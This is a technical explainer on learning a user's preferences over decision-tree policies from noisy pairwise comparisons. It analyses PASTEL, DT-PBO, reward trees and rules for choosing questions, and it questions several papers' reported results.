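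### What one answer does to the weights

After the user replies, PASTEL moves every estimate by

α (o − σ(θ̂·Δ)) Δ,

where o is 1 if the user picked the first tree and 0 otherwise, σ is the logistic function and α is the learning rate. This is a single step of logistic regression. PASTEL takes it once per answer and doesn't return to old answers later. Since β does not appear in the update, the estimate moves towards βθ.

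Suppose the model predicts an 88% chance that the user will pick the first tree. If the user picks it, the estimate moves by 0.12αΔ. If the user picks the other tree, the estimate moves by 0.88αΔ in the opposite direction, about seven times as far. With α|Δ|² = 1, one reversed answer lowers the predicted chance from 88% to 75%, and it takes five expected answers to the same question, a quarter of a 20-question session, to return it to 88%. If the user errs 12% of the time on such questions, the updates cancel out on average, but a short session may end before they do.

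Even a correct answer can move a weight the wrong way. In the auditor example, the true weights are (0.4, −0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and the estimate starts at zero. The auditor correctly prefers the three-leaf tree to the twelve-leaf tree, for which Δ = (0, −0.3, −0.45, −1). The estimate moves to 0.5α times this vector, so its largest weight in magnitude is negative and falls on testing the cart's position, which the auditor likes. The estimate's cosine similarity to the true weights is only 0.15, compared with −0.15 if the auditor had answered wrongly. PASTEL has to ask further questions to find out which feature was responsible for the preference.

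The effect of a surprising answer depends on α. If α is small and the weights start near zero, the predictions stay close to 50% throughout a short session. Each update is then scaled by about one half, and the estimate is nearly proportional to the average of the signed feature differences. Random flips do not change the direction of that average. If α is large, PASTEL learns faster, but its estimate keeps jumping after each surprising answer. The paper gives no value for α, so the effect of one wrong answer in the experiments is unknown.

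The three estimates do not protect against wrong answers, because all three receive the same answers and a reversed one pushes them all along the same Δ. They differ only because they started from different guesses, and those differences fade as answers accumulate. If all three end up agreeing, it may be only because the same wrong answers skewed them all.

### Breeding new trees

PASTEL runs a separate evolutionary search for each estimate. In every generation, it scores each tree by θ̂·f and selects parents by tournament: it draws a few trees at random, and the one with the highest score becomes a parent. With a set probability, two parents exchange randomly chosen branches. The program then mutates the results in one of three ways:

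- It replaces a test or an action with a random one.
- It rebuilds a branch by imitation learning, using only the recorded states that reach that branch.
- It cuts off a branch and puts a single action in its place.

PASTEL measures the features of each new tree, partly by running it to see how much reward it earns. These runs are slow, so PASTEL uses a rule from research on bandit problems to decide which trees to run. A session of 20 questions takes about five minutes of computing, compared with about one minute for the simpler method that also asks questions.

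Breeding can magnify an error in the weights. If wrong answers have given the position test a negative weight, the search produces trees without that test, and the user is then asked about those trees. However, each search starts again from the first set of trees, so once later answers correct the weight, the program doesn't have to breed from trees selected under the wrong one.

At the end, each of the three estimates votes for one tree, and a random draw settles ties. When many trees are nearly equal, slightly different estimates can easily vote for three different trees, and the draw then decides the recommendation. The user probably loses little if the three trees are similar. Averaging the three estimates first would be simple and would avoid the draw.

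### The experiments

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on CartPole with 20 questions and on PotholeWorld with 40. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduced PotholeWorld, in which an agent drives along 50 units of a three-lane road and observes only its position. The agent earns one point per unit travelled, reduced by 10% in the first lane, and loses 5 points for each pothole it hits in the other two lanes.

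In the layout they published, a tree with one leaf that always chooses the first lane earns about 45 points. Staying in the second lane means hitting 19 potholes, for a total of about −45. A tree that never uses the first lane and still avoids every pothole needs 18 leaves and earns 50. Size and reward therefore conflict in a way they hardly do in CartPole. (For PASTEL, Milani and colleagues made the difference in reward between the lanes adjustable, so the figures in their experiments may differ.)

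Topin and colleagues also designed the task so that pruning the best large tree does not give the best small one. With a tight depth limit, VIPER still trained its tree to copy its expert's lane changes and received little reward, while their method switched to the safe lane.

CartPole used the four features listed earlier. In PotholeWorld, the fourth feature records whether the tree takes one chosen action. Milani and colleagues simulated the users. For each task, they built 35 preference vectors, with values in steps of 0.25, and used three random seeds per vector.

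There are exactly 35 ways to split a total weight of 1 among four features in steps of a quarter, which matches the number of users, so each feature seems to have had a fixed preferred direction. It follows that 15 users gave reward no weight and only one gave weight to all four features. No user resembled the auditor, who has one strong preference, two moderate ones and a weak one.

The two baselines were VIPER, which picks the tree with the highest reward regardless of the user's preferences, and Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS). RDPS shows the user its current favourite next to a random challenger and keeps whichever tree the user picks. It estimates no weights, so the current favourite is the only information it keeps from earlier answers. If the best tree is the current favourite and the user errs in 10% of comparisons, that tree has only a 35% chance of remaining the favourite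 through ten more comparisons.

Alignment scores run from 0 for the worst tree found to 1 for the best. At β = 10, PASTEL averaged 0.987 in CartPole and 0.977 in PotholeWorld, clearly beating both baselines. In PotholeWorld, RDPS began with good trees but hardly improved with more questions, as one would expect when a single wrong answer can make it lose its best tree.

Milani and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each estimate and the true θ. In every run they sorted the three estimates from least to most similar, then averaged each position over all users and runs. All the curves rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to diminishing returns, arguing that further questions add little once the direction is good enough to rank the trees. Noise could also cause a plateau, because the estimate never settles completely with a constant learning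 rate and the rule for choosing questions increasingly selects near-ties. A run without noise would help separate the two explanations.

The paper also lacks an equal-weights baseline for judging the height of its curves. Equal weights, with the preferred directions that the Pareto filter already requires, have an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the 35 users' true weights.

### Which parts of PASTEL matter

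The researchers then removed or replaced one part of PASTEL at a time. The table gives the average alignment scores with their standard errors.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| No breeding, only the first trees | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, breeding afterwards | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
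| Random questions | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

Choosing questions at random did about as well as using the question rule. The paper describes a minor drop in both tasks with random questions, but their score in CartPole is 0.001 higher, and the difference in PotholeWorld is about the size of its standard error. So the rule's preference for near-ties made little difference at this noise level. The Pareto filter brought a small gain, clearer in CartPole.

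In PotholeWorld, one version of PASTEL never bred new trees, and another bred them only after the last question. Both learned their weights from comparisons among the first trees. The version that recommended one of those trees scored 0.935, but using the weights to breed new ones lowered the score to 0.716. Milani and colleagues attribute the low score to first trees that covered the good regions poorly, which gave the search a worse preference model.

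The result is also consistent with the earlier warning that a search can exploit errors in the weights that mattered little when comparing the existing trees. Full PASTEL shows the user some of the newly bred trees, and the user's answers can correct the weights before the final choice.

The standard error of 0.047 suggests that results varied widely between users, and some must have received trees much worse than the average. If the researchers had computed the standard error over all 105 runs, the standard deviation would be 0.48, but scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.716 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.45. They may instead have treated the 35 preference vectors as the observations, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28.

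### The noise test

For the noise test, Milani and colleagues ran PASTEL and both baselines in CartPole with β = 10, 30 and 50, which they call the easy, medium and hard regimes. PASTEL had the highest alignment score in all three, and its results varied less than those of RDPS. They conclude that PASTEL is more robust to preference noise.

The labels don't fit the formula. The paper prints the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form, where a higher β makes the user more reliable, so "hard" should be the least noisy regime. The paper calls β an inverse temperature, which agrees with the formula and with the usual convention, as in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024). It also describes the three values as creating "progressively more probabilistic disparity" between the best and worst trees, which is the effect of a higher β in the formula.

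The experiment's code may have divided the utility gap by β, which would make β a temperature, with higher values meaning more noise, as the labels imply. The scale of the features is also unclear. The paper lists rewards up to 500 and up to 1,024 leaves in CartPole and doesn't mention rescaling them. The next table shows how often a user would pick the better tree under each combination of these possibilities. It uses a utility gap of 0.05 for features that run from 0 to 1, and 50 for raw features. The gap of 50 is a 200-point difference in reward multiplied by a weight of 0.25.

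| Role of β | Features | β = 10, "easy" | β = 30, "medium" | β = 50, "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0 to 1 | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Inverse temperature | Raw | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Temperature | Raw | 99% | 84% | 73% |

If β is an inverse temperature and the features run from 0 to 1, the labels are backwards. PASTEL's main results, at β = 10, would then come from the noisiest setting, which would count in its favor. The error rates at this gap would run from 38% down to 8%, a range that includes the 20% suggested earlier as a cautious guess for people comparing close pairs of trees. But the test would include no setting noisier than the main experiment, so it couldn't show how PASTEL performs with more noise.

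With raw features and an inverse temperature, the answers would be almost free of noise in every regime, except on pairs with nearly equal utility. The test would then provide little evidence about robustness.

If β is a temperature and the features are raw, the labels are right and the test does what the researchers describe. If the features are rescaled, a temperature of 10 would mean that even with the widest possible gap between two options, the answer favors the better one only 52% of the time. It is hard to see how 20 such answers could produce an average score of 0.987. That leaves three plausible readings, and the paper doesn't report the share of reversed answers in each regime, which would have shown which one is correct.

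PASTEL's lead over the baselines doesn't depend on the order of the labels, but it is weak evidence of noise tolerance. VIPER uses no answers, so noise can't change its choice, and it does well for users who care mostly about reward. RDPS is easy to beat because it discards nearly everything the user has said. RDPS also doesn't breed trees to fit the user, and in the ablations breeding alone gave a gain of 0.10 in CartPole. Some of PASTEL's lead over RDPS in the noise test therefore probably comes from better trees rather than better handling of wrong answers. Running PASTEL without breeding at all three values of β would separate the two effects.

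In PASTEL's favour, it may well have received more wrong answers than RDPS at the same β. Its question rule selects predicted ties, while RDPS picks challengers at random and will often present an easy choice.

CartPole is also an easy environment in which to test noise, because even a crude estimate of the weights seems to be enough there. PASTEL did just as well in CartPole when it asked random questions, or when it asked all its questions before any breeding. In PotholeWorld, postponing the breeding cut the score by a quarter, so an imprecise estimate is more likely to hurt performance there, but the researchers did not vary the noise in that environment.

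They also did not report how well PASTEL recovered θ at different noise levels. The cosine curves cover only β = 10, and a high alignment score at β = 30 or 50 does not show how accurately PASTEL estimated θ. RDPS could not have served as a comparison because it does not estimate θ.

Finally, the simulated users made only the kind of error that PASTEL's logistic update assumes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common alternative in which the person follows the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This amounts to a 5% flip rate on top of the usual noise and would have been easy to add. Milani and colleagues cite *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* for their rationality coefficient, although that paper criticises this kind of model.

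### Why there were no real users

As in B-Pref, simulation gave the researchers true weights to compare the estimates with. They also cite a growing ethical concern that researchers run user studies for their own sake and burden participants without a clear benefit to the research. Since their question was how to build preferences into the training of readable policies, they relied on standard assumptions about how people answer.

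The researchers acknowledge that they assume fixed, linear preferences and that synthetic answers may not reflect the variety of real users. What counts as interpretable also depends on a person's background and experience, which the feature list does not account for. The researchers want real users to help decide how to present the trees before anyone deploys the system.

The PASTEL paper's ethical statement lists three ways the method could fail a user: the user may misunderstand their role, the estimated weights may be wrong, or the final tree may not satisfy the user's preferences even if the weights are right. As a partial remedy, PASTEL shows the user the weight for each feature and the recommended tree's score on it. An auditor who sees a negative weight on reward could object immediately, without answering another comparison. An error such as a weight on leaves that is half what it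 should be would be much harder to spot.

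## How does noise affect trees that represent the preferences themselves?

A program can store a user's preferences as a tree, with tests on the options and an estimated value at each leaf, rather than as a vector of weights. If the user reverses answers at random, the best test is still the best on average, but the program needs more answers to find it. A wrong test near the top also leaves fewer useful answers for the rest of the tree. In simulations with a thousand comparisons, similar trees still worked at error rates of up to about 20%.

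### How comparisons become a tree

*DT-PBO* searches for a user's favourite option with as few comparisons as possible. Most programs for this task use a Gaussian process, which estimates a smooth utility function and its uncertainty from the user's answers. A person can't easily see from such a model why one option ranks above another, so *DT-PBO* grows a tree that the user can read and correct.

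The options could be decision-tree policies, but we can avoid having two kinds of tree in one example by using sushi, one of the paper's test cases. Each piece of sushi has features such as its oiliness and price, and a test might ask whether the oiliness is at least 2. The program gives this test +1 for every comparison in which the winner passes and the loser fails, −1 for every comparison in which the reverse happens, and 0 if both options pass or both fail. The consistency score of the test is the size of the average, ignoring its sign:

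S = |Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N| / N,

where Zᵢ is the number for comparison i and N is the number of comparisons. A score of 1 means that the test puts every winner on one side and every loser on the other. The program tries every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values of a feature, keeps the test with the highest score, and repeats the search within each of the two groups.

If a test puts the two options of a comparison into different groups, that comparison plays no part in choosing the tests further down. The paper proves that this loses no information if the difference in utility between the groups outweighs all the differences within them. Otherwise the program gives up some information in return for a smaller tree. The loss seems small in practice. In a survey of real choices between breast-cancer screening programmes, trees grown this way predicted 63% of unseen answers, and trees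 that kept the separated comparisons predicted 60%. (Accuracy varied by about 30 percentage points from person to person, so the difference means little.)

### What one wrong answer does

Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, work through a tree built from three answers. The options, here called left, middle and right, have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the first of two features. The user prefers middle to left, middle to right, and left to right. The possible thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. (The second feature allows only the same two divisions.)

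For a test at 0.3, the three comparisons count +1, 0 and −1, so the score is 0. For a test at 0.6, they count 0, −1 and −1, so the score is 2/3, and the program uses this test first. It leaves only middle and left undivided, and a second test at 0.3 separates them. The finished tree has one leaf per option, and middle's leaf has the highest value.

The next table shows what happens if the user gets one of the three answers wrong.

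| Reversed answer | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.6 | First test | Apparent favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2/3 | 0.6 | Middle |
| Left over right | 2/3 | 0 | 0.3 | Middle |
| Middle over left | 2/3 | 2/3 | Tie | Left |
| Middle over right | 0 | 0 | None | None |

Reversing "left over right" changes the first test, so the tree looks different when read from the top, but it has the same three leaves and middle is still the favourite. Reversing "middle over left" changes the favourite. In the last row, the answers form a cycle, with middle above left, left above right and right above middle, so neither test separates winners from losers.

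An unstable tree can still give a stable recommendation. Someone who only wants a recommendation can ignore a change in the first test if the best leaf stays the same, but the change might mislead someone who reads the tree to learn what they care about.

### Why the best test is harder to find

A reversed answer swaps +1 and −1 and leaves 0 unchanged. If the user reverses a share ε of the answers at random, the expected average for every test shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original value. This doesn't change how the tests rank by expected average, but it narrows the gaps between them, so the wrong test is more likely to rank first by chance.

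Suppose a user only cares about avoiding oily sushi. Every question offers two pieces, one oily and one lean, and one of them is cheaper. In three quarters of the questions, the lean piece is the cheaper one. Without errors, the test on oiliness scores 1 and the test on price scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With 20% of answers reversed, the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.3.

The table gives the chance that the program picks price, or that the two tests tie with a bias towards price, when exactly a quarter of the questions offer a lean, expensive piece.

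 (With 12 or 28 questions, the two tests never tie.)

| | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 questions | 3% | 12% | 27% |
| 28 questions | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |

*DT-PBO* has a general bound on this kind of error. With N comparisons and K candidate tests, the chance that any measured score is off by t or more is at most

2K exp(−N t² / 2).

At a flip rate of 20%, both scores must be within 0.15 of their expected values, half the gap between them, to guarantee that the program chooses oiliness over price. The bound requires about 390 comparisons to ensure this with 95% probability, compared with 140 if the user never errs. The ratio is 1/(1 − 2ε)² = 2.8, the same factor by which flips raise the number of answers that a linear model needs near a tie. The bound is very cautious, since 28 comparisons already reduce the error to 3% in the table. The paper uses the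 bound to motivate the score, not to guarantee that the program picks the right test.

Real problems have more than two candidate tests, and irrelevant ones can score well by chance. Suppose there are 20 more features unrelated to the user's taste, and each separates all 12 pairs. When 20% of answers are wrong, oiliness has an expected score of 0.6, and there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the 20 scores 0.67 or more. Without errors, oiliness would score 1, and the chance that any of the 20 matched it would be about 1%. Here too, a designer who adds features to avoid missing a relevant one makes the tree more sensitive to noise.

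Errors that are most common on close pairs can change which test is best on average. Suppose 60% of the questions differ only in price, which changes the user's utility by 0.05, and 40% differ only in oiliness, which changes it by 0.3. If the user is perfectly consistent, price scores 0.6 and oiliness 0.4, so price comes first. With Bradley–Terry noise at β = 10, the user answers correctly 62% of the time on price and 95% on oiliness. The expected scores fall to 0.15 for price and 0.36 for oiliness, so oiliness comes first. The consistency score counts every answer equally, however strongly the user feels, so in this case the errors add information about the strength of the user's preferences that perfect answers would not provide.

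### Why early mistakes matter most

Once a test puts the two options in a comparison into different groups, that comparison can't help choose later tests. If a test divides the options in half and the pairs are random, it separates about half of the pairs and leaves about a quarter in each group. In a session of 40 comparisons, all 40 are available for choosing the first test, about ten for each second-level test, and two or three for each third-level test.

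A wrong first test uses up answers in the same way. If the program puts price first in the sushi example, that test separates the two pieces in every comparison, leaving no comparisons for choosing another test. The finished tree divides sushi by price alone and has no test for oiliness. With more varied questions, some comparisons would remain, but the program would have to learn the preference for lean sushi separately among the cheap and expensive pieces, with about a quarter of the answers each time.

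Mistakes lower in the tree affect fewer options but are harder to avoid. When a group has one comparison left, any test that separates its two options scores a perfect 1, whether or not the user answered correctly. The program can require a minimum score or a minimum number of comparisons before it adds a test, but it doesn't by default. In the screening survey, the trees fitted 97% of the answers they learned from but only 63% of unseen ones. Each person supplied only 16 answers for learning and two for testing, and Gaussian processes also did poorly, so the shortage of answers may have contributed as much as errors did.

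The program can correct an early mistake because it rebuilds the whole tree after every answer. Bewley and Lecue's original method instead started each update from the current tree. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found that this locked the program into poor early solutions, and switched to growing a new tree at each update. The tree's tests still tended to stabilize as answers accumulated.

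### How the leaves get their values

Once the tests are in place, the program estimates a value v for each leaf. All comparisons count again at this stage except those between two options in the same leaf, since these have the same value and the model predicts a 50% chance for each. The program assumes probit noise with standard deviation σ_noise, and before seeing any answers it expects the leaf values to follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ_prior. The most probable values are those that minimise

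−Σ ln Φ((v_winner − v_loser) / (√2 σ_noise)) + Σ v² / (2 σ_prior²).

The first sum runs over the comparisons and penalises values that contradict the answers. The second runs over the leaves and pulls their values towards zero. If we measure the values in units of the noise, by writing v = σ_noise u, the expression becomes

−Σ ln Φ((u_winner − u_loser) / √2) + (σ_noise² / σ_prior²) Σ u² / 2.

The two standard deviations now appear only as a ratio. Doubling both doubles every leaf value but changes neither the predictions nor the ranking.

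The ratio controls how much weight the program gives each answer. In the three-option example, the default ratio of 1/4 gives leaf values of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in units of the noise. The model then predicts that middle beats left 81% of the time and right 96% of the time. A ratio of 4 lowers these predictions to 56% and 63% but doesn't change the order of the options. *DT-PBO* found that the ratio made little difference to the final result except at extreme values. So misjudging how noisy the user is should do less harm than choosing a wrong test.

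The program also attaches a normal distribution to each leaf value to show its uncertainty. This distribution treats the tests as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a wrong answer put a test in the wrong place. After a short, noisy session, a user who sees a narrow range on a leaf could easily trust its value too much.

### Noise tests with simulated users

To test the program with noisy answers, *DT-PBO* used eight standard mathematical functions as simulated users, with two to six features each. The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of options for each function and took the median utility gap as its scale. They then set the noise so that

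P(user prefers the first option) = Φ(gap / (r × median gap)).

The parameter r means the same thing for every function, unlike a β shared between tasks. By this formula, the user is right at the median gap 84% of the time when r = 1 and 69% of the time when r = 2.

In the noisy settings, the tree's regret after 200 comparisons was no higher than that of the Gaussian-process models, except on one six-feature function. Without noise, the tree also had higher regret than the stronger Gaussian process on a second smooth function, so noise seems to have removed the Gaussian process's advantage there. One plausible reason is that a leaf pools the answers about many options, so a single wrong answer has less effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

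The result is encouraging for trees compared with Gaussian processes. It is weaker evidence about short sessions, because few people would answer 200 questions and the simulated errors followed the same probit model that the learner assumes. *DT-PBO* also can't use "about the same" as an answer, so a real user who sees no difference has to guess.

Quadt and colleagues used sessions of a more realistic length. Their program, DT-PBO-NSGA, breeds new options while it questions the user, much as PASTEL does. It keeps undominated options first, then those in highly valued leaves, and then those that differ most from the rest. It asks one question per objective in each of four rounds, so sessions range from eight questions for two objectives to 20 for five.

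The researchers added normally distributed errors to the simulated users' utilities and compared their program with one that learns a Gaussian process and another, DT-EMOA, that learns a tree from feature differences. All three generally got worse as the noise increased but still performed fairly well at moderate levels. The noise had a fixed size on the utility scale, so the averages over all problems don't correspond to any single flip rate.

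They also varied a setting, λ, that controls how strongly the program favours questions about two options in the current best leaf. Answers to these questions let it divide that leaf further and concentrate on a smaller region. With perfect answers, a very high λ worked best. Compared with the default of 1.5, it improved the average utility of the final options by 0.21 and worsened the utility of the best one by only 0.03. With noise of 0.1, both settings gave the same average, but the default's best option was better by 0.15.

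When a user's answers are noisy, the program should ask fewer questions that compare options within the best leaf and more that compare options from different leaves. Options in the same leaf tend to be close in utility, so the user makes more mistakes when comparing them, and one mistake can lead the program to stop searching the part of the leaf that contains the user's favourite. DT-PBO-NSGA is partly protected against this because it keeps an archive of good options from the whole Pareto frontier and can return to a region it had left.

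### Noise in reward trees

The reward trees of Bewley and colleagues have a harder job, because the user compares whole recordings of behaviour and the program has to work out which moments deserve the credit. It does this in four steps:

1. Estimate a total score for each recording from all the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Give each leaf a reward by averaging the scores of the recordings that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there.
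3. Add the test that most reduces the number of answers the tree predicts wrongly, and repeat.
4. Prune tests that contribute too little.

The experiments used three simulated flying tasks: following another aircraft, chasing one that moves erratically, and approaching a runway. A program with a known reward function answered in place of a user, making 1,000 comparisons between 200 recordings, so each recording appeared in ten comparisons on average. A regret of 0 means flying as well as an agent with access to the true reward, and 1 means flying at random. With perfect answers, the median regret on the three tasks, in that order, was 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for the trees, and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks.

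They then made the simulated user less reliable, either through random errors or through recency bias. To produce random errors, they raised the noise in the Bradley–Terry model until the user reached a chosen error rate on a separate set of recordings. To produce recency bias, they gave earlier moments less weight, as B-Pref did with its short-sighted teacher. The performance of both trees and neural networks did not drop significantly until the error rate passed around 20%. The networks performed better in most cases, but their advantage tended to shrink as the errors or the bias increased. It did not shrink under random errors when performance was measured by how well the learned rewards ranked recordings.

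The 20% threshold matches the cautious guess for people's error rate when they compare close pairs of trees. However, many mistakes can average out over 1,000 comparisons. Performance did not fall much with a quarter of the comparisons, but that was a separate test with perfect answers, and even 250 comparisons is far more than 40. The actual error rate may also have been higher than the stated one late in training, because the agent's recordings were probably more alike by then than those in the separate set.

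In an earlier experiment with reward trees, Bewley and Lecue collected about 600 answers on each of four tasks from a total of 62 people. The program had already learned all four tasks from a simulated user's answers about the same recordings. With the human answers, the agents did almost as well as before at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed at a maze and a driving task. The researchers blame the recordings. In the driving task, for example, most of the successful runs went straight ahead, so the tree rewarded driving straight ahead. But the simulated user's answers about the same recordings had led to good driving, so something about the human answers must have contributed. The participants rated the two failed tasks as the hardest to judge, which would fit a higher error rate, though disagreement between participants could have had the same effect.

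### How unstable are the trees?

Few studies measure instability directly. Bewley and Lecue report that their final method was much more robust to small changes in the data than the alternatives they tried. One alternative estimated the recordings' scores with the Bradley–Terry model, but with that model, a single wrong answer often reordered the ranking dramatically. They chose a least-squares version of Thurstone's model instead.

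Bewley and colleagues later returned to Bradley–Terry and found that the choice made little difference. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because the later team used a different fitting procedure and rescaled the scores afterwards. When only a few answers connect a recording to the others, a Bradley–Terry estimate can grow without limit, so the details of the fit matter. Neither report covers how often changing one answer would move a test in the finished tree.

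Some researchers avoid the abrupt choice between tests by training the tree gradually, as they would a neural network. In these differentiable trees, a test can combine several features and send an option partly down both branches. A wrong answer should then shift the tests slightly rather than replace one with another. But *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* rejects differentiable trees for reward learning because tests on many features are far harder to interpret, which defeats the purpose of using a tree.

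### When is a tree better than a list of weights?

A tree can learn a threshold, such as a dislike of policies with more than ten leaves, from the user's answers alone, while a linear model can represent it only if the designer has supplied a feature for it.

Some of Quadt and colleagues' simulated users were nearly indifferent across a broad middle range and strongly disliked anything outside it. DT-EMOA uses only the difference between two options, so like a linear model it can't distinguish a difference inside that range from one at its edge. For these users, DT-EMOA's best option ranked 2.9 on average among those of the three programs, close to last, while DT-PBO-NSGA's ranked 1.2.

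Even without noise, the program may not find a preference that a tree can represent. One example is the auditor who likes a position test in six-leaf policies and dislikes it in fifteen-leaf ones. A tree can express this by testing size first and then position. But if every question compares two policies of the same size, a test on size separates no pairs and scores 0. A test on position also scores 0, because the answers about small policies cancel out the answers about large ones. With both scores at 0, the program can't find the first test unless some questions compare small policies with large ones.

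Trees do worst on linear preferences. A constant trade-off between two features produces a diagonal boundary between better and worse options, which a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate with a staircase. Each step requires another test and has to be learned from only some of the user's answers, while a linear model uses every answer to estimate a few weights. In the flying experiments, the trees trailed the neural networks most on the task whose true reward was a simple linear function. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the reward becomes less linear, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

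With 20 to 40 noisy answers, a short list of weights is therefore safer if the user's trade-offs are roughly steady. A tree becomes more attractive when the user has firm cut-offs and the questions include options on both sides of them.

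## Which questions should be asked when some answers will be wrong?

When a user values two decision trees almost equally, their choice shows precisely how they trade one feature against another, but it is also the choice they are most likely to get wrong. With only 20 to 40 questions, a program needs pairs that divide the plausible feature weights and that the user can still tell apart.

### Making a near-tie easier

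*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move. The user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve that range if the user answered correctly, but the two speeds look the same. A choice between 2 and 8 divides the range at the same midpoint, and most users could answer it.

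The same trick can work for trees. Suppose the program needs to determine whether 25 points of reward are worth more to the auditor than one leaf. If it shows the auditor two trees that differ by 25 points and one leaf, the utility gap is 0.005, and at β = 10 the auditor answers correctly 51% of the time. If the trees differ by 250 points and ten leaves, the question tests the same trade-off, but the gap is ten times as wide and the auditor is right 62% of the time.

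This only works if such trees exist, and good CartPole trees often earn the same reward. The user's weights are also unknown, so the program has to evaluate each question by averaging over all weights that are still plausible.

### Entropy pursuit

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, treat the user as a noisy channel. The user's weights determine a true answer to each question, and the channel sometimes reverses it before the program sees it. Let u be the probability, given the program's current beliefs, that the user truly prefers the first option, and let ε be the flip rate. The expected information from the answer is

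h(u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε) − h(ε), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The formula measures information in bits. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The formula's value is largest at u = ½, so the program should pick the pair that divides its beliefs most evenly. An even split yields 1 bit without errors, 0.53 bits at a flip rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20% and 0.12 at 30%. An 80-to-20 split yields only 0.18 bits at a 20% flip rate.

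Twenty questions at a 20% flip rate therefore yield at most 5.6 bits, enough to shrink the volume of plausible weights to roughly 1/47 of the original, whereas twenty perfect answers could shrink it to about a millionth.

Pallone and colleagues prove that a program loses nothing by choosing one question at a time. The most information an answer can give is the same at every step, whatever the user has said before, so a program that always finds an even split does as well as possible. With this kind of noise, an even split always exists if the program can invent options freely. If the options are fixed, it may have to accept an uneven split, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from an even one.

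The method's weak point is its assumption that the flip rate is the same for every question. This would mean a user is as likely to answer wrongly when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second as when choosing between 2 and 8.

### Subtracting the user's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues also choose the question with the highest expected information, but they let the error rate depend on how close the options are. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that a user with given weights picks the first option, the information gain is

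h(average of p) − average of h(p),

where both averages run over the plausible weights. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer, and the second how unsure the user would be. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

Bıyık and colleagues compare this rule with volume removal, a popular earlier rule that picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most weights. For two options, a question's score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. The score is highest when p̄ is ½, even if that is only because every user would be guessing. They prove that showing the user two identical options gets the highest possible score. In practice, volume removal works because the search for a question usually stops before it finds such a pair.

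To compare the rules, suppose β is 10 and a program has narrowed the user down to the auditor or the operator, each equally likely. It can ask about the three-leaf and twelve-leaf trees from the first example. It can also ask about a near-tie, in which the first tree has one leaf and one level fewer than the second but earns 31 points less. The auditor prefers the first tree by 0.01, and the operator prefers the second by 0.01. The table also includes two poor questions.

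| Question | Wrong answers | Volume removal | Entropy pursuit, ε = 20% | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tree twice | – | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten fewer leaves, otherwise equal | 28% | 0.40 | 0 bits | 0.03 bits |
| The near-tie | 48% | 0.50 | 0.28 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Three leaves or twelve | 16% | 0.47 | 0.28 bits | 0.42 bits |

Entropy pursuit rates the last two questions equally, because a correct answer to either would identify the user. Volume removal picks the near-tie. Information gain rates the last question more than 200 times as highly as the near-tie, because users would almost be guessing on the near-tie. It also gives a low score to the question about ten fewer leaves, since the auditor and the operator both prefer the smaller tree. So information gain favours an easy question only if the plausible users would answer it differently.

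In simulations with four robot tasks, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal on every task. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. The researchers then tested the two rules on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The user study shows that volume removal is a poor choice for people, but it doesn't show that information gain is better than random questions, because it didn't include any.

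The rule also depends on its model of the user. If the program assumes too high a β, it will overrate close pairs. The formula also doesn't account for pairs that are hard for reasons other than closeness, such as two long trees that take minutes to read. A designer can subtract a penalty for such questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the program should stop asking once the penalty for every remaining question exceeds the value of its information. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time.

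### Searching for an exchange rate

Shao and colleagues approach near-ties from the other side. Their users never give a wrong answer, but report a tie when the utility gap is below a small threshold. The program looks for those ties on purpose, because a tie shows how much of one thing the user would exchange for another. It works in four steps:

1. Find the best policy for each objective separately, and have the user compare these policies to pick a benchmark.
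2. Choose further policies whose scores point in directions that the earlier ones don't cover. This needs no answers from the user.
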